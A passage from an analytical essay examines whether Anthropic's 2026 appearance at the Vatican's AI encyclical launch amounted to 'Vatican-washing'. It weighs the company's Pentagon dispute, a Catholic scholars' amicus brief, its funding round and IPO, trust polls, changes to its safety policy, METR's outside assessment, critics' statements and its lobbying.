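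The Pentagon could also cite the letter on one point. Leo objects to leaving AI's morality to "a few", and Hegseth said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide the future of the armed forces. But Leo also tells researchers to take responsibility for the moral implications of their work. A supplier that declines a job and offers to help its customer switch to a competitor, as Amodei repeatedly did, takes that responsibility without controlling what the customer does.

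### The Catholic scholars' brief

Fourteen Catholic scholars defended Anthropic's limits in an amicus brief, a document outsiders file to inform the judges. They submitted it to the appeals court on 16 March and a final version on 22 April, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Charles Camosy organised the brief, and Green was among the signers. They first submitted it more than two months before the encyclical, so they were relying on older Catholic teaching.

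Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) quotes the scholars' argument that Anthropic had tried to uphold "minimal standards of ethical conduct for technical progress". They wrote that clear boundaries on a technology's use reflect "caution, not defiance" when it can violate life, dignity and freedom. They objected to autonomous weapons for reasons close to those Leo later gave. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown* reports their view that such weapons "obscure human agency" and shift responsibility from people to machines. The scholars called Anthropic "a responsible and moral corporate citizen".

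The brief shows that Anthropic did not invent its overlap with Catholic thought for the Vatican launch. It is weaker support for Anthropic's military record as a whole, because the scholars were defending two refusals and "minimal standards" is modest praise. They spoke for themselves, not for the Church, and at least one signer, Green, had been advising the company. Catholic theologians returned to the court on 20 October, five months after the encyclical, to support a rehearing. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that they and former national security officials argued that Anthropic's position conformed with Catholic teaching and strengthened America's lead in AI. Leo would accept the first argument more readily than the second.

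### Did the refusal show sincerity?

Hegseth called Anthropic's stand "corporate virtue-signaling", which is a version of the washing charge. The order of events makes that hard to believe. Anthropic's two limits had been in its Pentagon terms from the start, and it defended them in private emails before newspapers reported the dispute. It also refused to drop them after Hegseth had told its chief executive what the punishment would be. Even the appeals judges who ruled against the company wrote that they had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions".

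Most of Anthropic's financial risk lay outside the $200 million agreement. Hegseth threatened to cut the company off from everyone who worked with the military, which would include Amazon and Google, the suppliers of much of its computing. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*.

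The refusal also made Anthropic more popular. *Interactive Timeline* (2026), an anonymous website, records in its February entries that Claude ranked first among free apps on Apple's American chart. The government told Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the ban. She replied that her injunction had held off the damage, so the increase did not show that the ban was harmless. If Anthropic had been interested only in its image, it could have found a much safer way to improve it. It may have expected public sympathy, but it could not have counted on a judge to block the ban within a month.

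Brian Merchant, who accuses Anthropic of "ethical AI theater", objects that it kept making deals with the Trump administration. The court record supports this. In April, a month after suing, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. It gave government partners access and committed resources at no cost to national security customers, and Amodei discussed further collaboration at the White House. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* had already described Amodei's conciliatory statement of 5 March as "corporate groveling". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that after winning in August, the company said it remained focused on "working productively with the government".

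Anthropic had not claimed to oppose the administration or military work in general, so these dealings were not hypocritical. Amodei said during the dispute that he wanted a deal. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he offered to keep supplying the Pentagon until a competitor willing to do the work he had refused could take over. Merchant's objection is more damaging to the popular picture of Anthropic as the company that stood up to the military. Someone who saw Olah beside a pope calling for AI to be "disarmed" could easily have formed that picture, and Olah did not mention the cyber operations or the war planning in Rome.

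## Whether Anthropic gained from the appearance and became more accountable

Brian Merchant argued that months of "ethical AI theater" paid off for Anthropic on 28 May, when it announced its $65 billion funding round. The announcement came three days after Olah's speech in Rome, but Anthropic and its investors had reportedly agreed on the price before the Vatican named him as a speaker.

### The funding round and the stock market listing

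In February Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, excluding the new money. By mid-April it was resisting offers at about $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the offers had passed $900 billion. In mid-May Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to raise $30 billion at $900 billion, also excluding the new money. The investment firms Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital were to lead the round.

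The same four firms led the round that Anthropic announced after the launch. The $965 billion valuation included the $65 billion of new money, so the investors still valued the company at $900 billion before their investment, and the appearance in Rome had not raised that figure.

The amount grew from $30 billion to $65 billion, and the publicity could in principle have attracted more investors. But large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the total, and on 12 May Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) had described $30 billion as a minimum. No investor appears to have said that the pope influenced its decision.

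Sales explain Anthropic's valuation much better than the appearance with the Pope does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*, credits a surge in consumer users, businesses' adoption of the programming tool Claude Code, and the limited preview of the Mythos model. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its current sales, rose from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to about $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. Investors valued the company at roughly 27 times that revenue in February and just over 20 times in May, so the valuations show no sign that they were paying extra for moral prestige.

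Anthropic did not mention the Vatican when it announced the round, and the investors it quoted talked mostly about customers and growth. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks came closest to Merchant's point when he praised how the company's "culture, mission, and commercial momentum" reinforced one another. A reputation for ethics probably helps Anthropic recruit staff and win customers. But it had built that reputation over five years, and the investors had formed their view of the company before Olah spoke.

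Anthropic got some publicity from the event. Associated Press' *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) ran with a portrait of Olah taken at the end of the encyclical's presentation, so readers of the funding news also saw the company's co-founder at the Vatican. But a column for investors, Miami Herald's *Pope Leo XIV teams with Anthropic founder, warning on dangers of AI*, predicted that the encyclical would encourage lawmakers in Europe and Latin America to set tighter standards, raising costs for the whole industry, including Anthropic.

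The stock market listing came six months later, and expectations for it changed so much that any effect of the appearance would be impossible to detect. In September, *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company hoped to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. By 10 November, after shares in companies tied to AI data centres fell sharply, Anthropic was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each. *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion* (Chapman, 2026) and *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) gave quite different valuations on the same day, presumably because they counted the company's shares differently.

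Demand was stronger than that. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, Fortune reported.

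Investors had concerns other than ethics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) lists spending, debt, regulation and whether AI companies can turn growth into profit. Chapman wrote that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was more than $16 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier, but the company had yet to make a profit. The appearance came before the listing, but there is no evidence that it affected the price.

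### Polls of trust in Anthropic

Money is only one kind of gain. The charge of Vatican-washing depends more directly on whether people came to think better of the company.

The pope had credibility to lend. He had the highest net favourability of the public figures tested in an Economist/YouGov survey that began four days after the launch (Scanlon, *Poll*). Anthropic also had room to gain, because most Americans had no view of it. In Morning Consult polling from March and April, 73% of adults did not know whether they trusted the company or had no opinion, while 17% trusted it and 9% did not (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Only 47% of registered voters in a March survey had heard of Anthropic (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*).

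Anthropic already had a good name among people who knew it. On 19 May, six days before the launch, Axios (2026) published a ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands, in which Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Anthropic's net trust score, the share of people who trust it minus the share who do not, rose by 1.4 points in the year to April, while the scores of seven of the ten leading AI brands in Laughlin's report fell.

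Claude's app was gaining users too. Its share of the American market rose from 1.5% to 4% in February, according to figures in Digiday. Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon took place that month, but too late to explain all of the growth. Critics who say the company benefits from looking more ethical than its rivals may be right, but most of the evidence for that benefit predates the trip to Rome.

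No pollster appears to have published answers to the same question about trust in Anthropic from both before and after the launch. Morning Consult surveys people about the brand every day, so it could probably make the comparison, but the data in its report stop at the end of April.

The closest later measurement of trust is a CNBC poll that TechSpot reported in August. Only 24% of Americans aged 18 to 34 trusted Dario Amodei to act responsibly on AI, which placed him seventh of nine technology leaders, behind Sam Altman of OpenAI at 31% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at 29%. The poll covered one age group and measured trust in Amodei, not the company, so comparing it with the May ranking can't show that trust fell. Still, it gives no clear sign that the pope's goodwill improved young Americans' view of Anthropic's leaders.

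General polls would miss a gain among smaller groups, such as bishops, Catholic hospital managers or European officials. Lorena Jaume-Palasí's argument was about officials, and nobody seems to have surveyed them.

### The promise to pause

Olah asked for people who would tell the labs when they were failing. Critics could already point to a promise Anthropic had dropped in February from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it set itself in 2023.

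The original policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy institute, confirms that the company had committed to pausing both development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready.

The policy had some effect. Anthropic (2026) writes that the policy pushed it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. It also writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

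On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the automatic commitment to stop. Instead, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

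Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

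The technical difficulties are real, and outsiders learn more from the new reports than they did from the old policy. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is also a reason for caution, and the executive's explanation is about competition. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. They have good grounds, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as stopping began to look expensive.

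All of this happened three months before the launch, so the appearance had no part in it. Afterwards, the company could have answered its critics by restoring the promise, but it did not. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The next version, which revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and changed some terminology, took effect on 26 May, the day after Olah's speech. The date is almost certainly a coincidence, since redrafting such a policy takes more than a day.

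On 4 June Anthropic returned to the subject of pausing in a post about "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that designs its own successors without human help. Jack Clark, another co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. They argued that the world needed a way to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development so that society and safety research could catch up.

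According to the National Catholic Register, Charles Camosy told EWTN News that the post seemed in line with Leo's wish to "disarm" AI. Leo's encyclical also defends slowing down, but the post did not mention it, and the post's main concern, machines that build better machines, is hardly a theme of the encyclical. Clark and Favaro wanted countries and companies to slow down together, because otherwise "the least cautious actors" might catch up. These conditions were familiar from February. The post came ten days after the appearance, and nothing in it suggests that the pope inspired it.

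It also bound Anthropic to very little. The company promised to discuss the problem with policymakers, researchers and the public and to publish the results. It did not say what it would do if others refused to slow down.

### METR, the November statement and the delay

The most serious test of Olah's request came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic gave it access to internal data, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research, which is a step towards what Clark and Favaro had warned about.

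Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a sensible reason to keep some research secret. But readers have to take METR's word for its central finding, and the company under examination decided how much of the evidence they could check.

In a separate review, METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is very close to what Olah had asked for, since METR knew the facts and publicly told the company that it had got something wrong.

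Within days, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI has greatly accelerated. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism may have prompted the statement, but the listing could also explain it, because a company selling shares can be liable for leaving out important risks.

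The appearance in Rome is a less likely cause of METR's access, because the February policy had already introduced the risk reports and Anthropic said then that it was running trials of outside review. In his speech, Olah described a kind of criticism that the company had begun to allow three months earlier.

Other critics had no special access. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise dropped in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and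 the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Anthropic's months of consultation, in Rome and elsewhere, had plainly not won over these critics. If the appearance was meant to protect the company from attacks on its character, it failed with the people who follow AI safety most closely. Shareholders seemed less troubled, since the share price rose the next day.

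On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

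The pause on releases is the best evidence that Anthropic will slow down without waiting for its rivals. In February an executive called unilateral commitments senseless. Nine months later the company accepted a delay on its own, less than two weeks after it began answering to public shareholders. The pause also resembles the old policy because it lasts until the safeguards are better.

The delay is small, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. Smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, which probably helps explain why the delay is so short. The forecast comes from a model and could be wrong, but even a delay ten times as long would be less than a month. Anthropic also set the terms itself and can change them.

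Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He may have been responding to METR, to the November statement or to worries inside the company, and we can't tell which from the order of events. There is less reason to credit the pope, because his letter had already been public for six months. Leo wanted the public to have a say in any slowdown, but in this case a chief executive decided how large it would be.

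### Lobbying and pressure for binding rules

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. The quarter ended eight weeks before the launch, so the launch cannot have caused the spending. Companies must list the subjects they raised with officials on federal disclosure forms, but not the positions they took, so Anthropic's public positions are a better guide to what it wants.

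Those positions mostly favour laws that make AI companies disclose more. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In February it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards. It also set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder", proposed rules that would become stricter as the risks grew.

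Its record on stricter laws is less consistent. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, in particular by removing powers to act against a developer before harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Clark criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act and said it could hurt smaller companies, although its sponsor had aimed it at the largest developers.

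Many of Anthropic's competitors have asked for much less regulation, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that technology companies had pushed the White House to oppose regulation. Anthropic's lobbying therefore doesn't match Metzinger's idea of a company that talks about ethics to avoid regulation. But a disclosure law still lets the company decide whether to build or release a model, and Leo also wants independent oversight. Anthropic had taken these positions before May, and the appearance does not seem to have changed them.

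Survey data show no clear sign that the public became more relaxed about regulation after the launch. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of about 1,300 American adults in February and March, most of whom were questioned again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% before the launch and 68% after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, a change well beyond chance, so the survey could detect a real shift in opinion.

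The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans in September supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Straits Times reported that investors feared closer scrutiny of the industry after the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections. This evidence counts against the idea that seeing an AI executive beside the pope reassured Americans in general, but it doesn't show that the encyclical greatly increased demand for new laws. Local anger about data centres and fears about jobs are more obvious causes of the pressure on the industry than a papal letter.

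Officials in Washington did not treat Anthropic more leniently after the launch. The Pentagon, for example, kept the supply-chain designation that the company was fighting in court. Nobody seems to have identified a law or enforcement decision that the appearance weakened or advanced in Europe or Latin America, where the Miami Herald columnist expected the letter to matter most.

The Vatican and Anthropic do not appear to have announced another joint event since May, or any formal arrangement for the Church to examine the company's work. Anthropic's known links with Catholics since then have been mainly with individual scholars, such as the theologians who supported it in court in October. Camosy suggested in June that Leo visit Silicon Valley and that the Church lead a global movement for ethical AI. METR and the Center for AI Safety criticized Anthropic in November for what they saw as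 its failures, but the Church does not seem to have taken a public position on either criticism.
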